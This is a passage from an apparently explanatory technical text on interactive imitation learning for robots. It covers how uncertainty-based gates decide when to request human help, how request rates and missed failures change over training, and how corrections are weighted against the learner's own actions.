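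One query per eight decisions is a good result when a program answers the queries. At that rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would interrupt a person every 0.8 seconds, unless one intervention could cover a cluster of requests.

### When requests should become rarer

A gate should request help less often as the learner improves. Each answered request adds training data from the state that triggered it, so the learner should be less uncertain there after retraining. A request rate measured at one moment therefore doesn't show how much work the gate will cause over months.

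Suppose that in one kind of state, the epistemic variance is 0.04/n after n answers from the expert, noise in the situation adds 0.004, and the threshold is 0.01. After six answers the total variance is 0.0107, and after seven it is 0.0097, so the requests stop. If the noise is 0.012 instead, the total never falls below the threshold, so the robot keeps asking no matter how well it has learned to imitate the expert.

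A driving learner with a high dropout spread in every right turn could keep requesting help there indefinitely. Leaving the noise term out of the score prevents this only if the spread shrinks, which it did not do in the single linear unit described earlier.

Thresholds set by a quantile keep triggering requests for a different reason, since 1% of the learner's states will always be among its most uncertain 1%. ThriftyDAgger's budget is therefore a minimum as well as a maximum, and someone has to lower it once the learner needs less help. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget after training than during it, and a lower one at night, when fewer people are available. Lowering the budget at night saves effort by accepting more risk, since the robot needs just as much help then.

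Li and colleagues' progress-based gate avoids the problem. They keep its settings fixed through all rounds of training, and it should trigger less often as the robot stalls or drops things less often.

A falling request rate can also hide a rise in missed failures. Suppose a robot makes 80 requests in its first round of training and gets into 20 dangerous situations, 16 of them after a request. In a later round, it makes 10 requests and gets into 10 dangerous situations, only one of them after a request. The human workload has fallen by almost 90%, but missed failures have risen from 4 to 9. This could happen if retraining shrinks the spread everywhere while the threshold stays the same.

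### Learning mostly from difficult moments

A gate that saves labels also changes which states the learner trains on. Suppose a camera can't distinguish two situations. In 98 of 100 cases the expert steers straight (0), and in the other two steers 0.3 to avoid something. A learner trained on ordinary driving with squared error would steer the average, 0.006. If the gate triggers mainly in the rare cases, so that they make up half of the data, the learner would steer 0.15 in both situations, which is closer to the expert's action in the rare cases but further from it in the common ones.

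Keeping the original demonstrations in the training set limits this effect, but it doesn't necessarily preserve what the learner already does well in the states it reaches on its own. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) criticises HG-DAgger for discarding everything the learner did without help. The next learner can then behave very differently from the last one and fail in states where nobody has corrected it yet. The paper's proposed remedy, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps the learner's own actions as training data and gives the corrections more weight. For 1,000 corrections to count as much as 9,000 of the learner's own actions, for example, each correction needs nine times the weight.

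This remedy makes sense when a person is watching, because a person who doesn't step in has at least roughly approved the learner's action. *MILE* (2025) builds on the same idea and argues that most methods ignore the feedback in states where the expert leaves the robot alone.

When a dropout gate doesn't request help, nobody may have been watching. The lack of a request means only that the spread was low, and a learner that is confidently wrong also has a low spread. Training on its unchecked actions as if a person had approved them would reinforce the mistakes that the gate can't detect. A robot-gated method therefore saves watching time, but its unflagged steps provide no human judgement to learn from.

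Some skew in the data can be useful. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) notes that human demonstrations are always unbalanced to begin with, and that this can make even strong learning methods fail on simple tasks. A set of driving recordings may be mostly straight road, and adding difficult turns could improve it. In UAIL, training with the active filter produced a better network than training on all of the older recordings. Automatic reweighting can also help, but the best method depends on the data, so an engineer can't just apply a standard correction afterward.

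VR-DAgger's second round may show the limits of choosing clips by uncertainty. Between 50 and 100 corrections, full review raised success from 84% to 92% on the hard drawer task and from 83% to 98% on the hard valve task. With clips, success stayed at 86% on the drawer and rose from 89% to 92% on the valve. One would expect this if the highest dropout scores kept falling on the same kind of moment while a person watching the whole run noticed other mistakes. But on the standard pan task, the second round raised success more with clips (from 54% to 72%) than with full review (from 56% to 67%), so the pattern is only suggestive.

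Random requests, which Luijkx and colleagues used to check confident decisions, would also help to balance the data. In the invented session, the gate with short interventions left the learner in control for 86 minutes. A random 4-second takeover every 10 minutes would add about eight handovers to the existing 60, and roughly half a minute of human control. Most of the added handovers would interrupt the person while the robot was doing fine.
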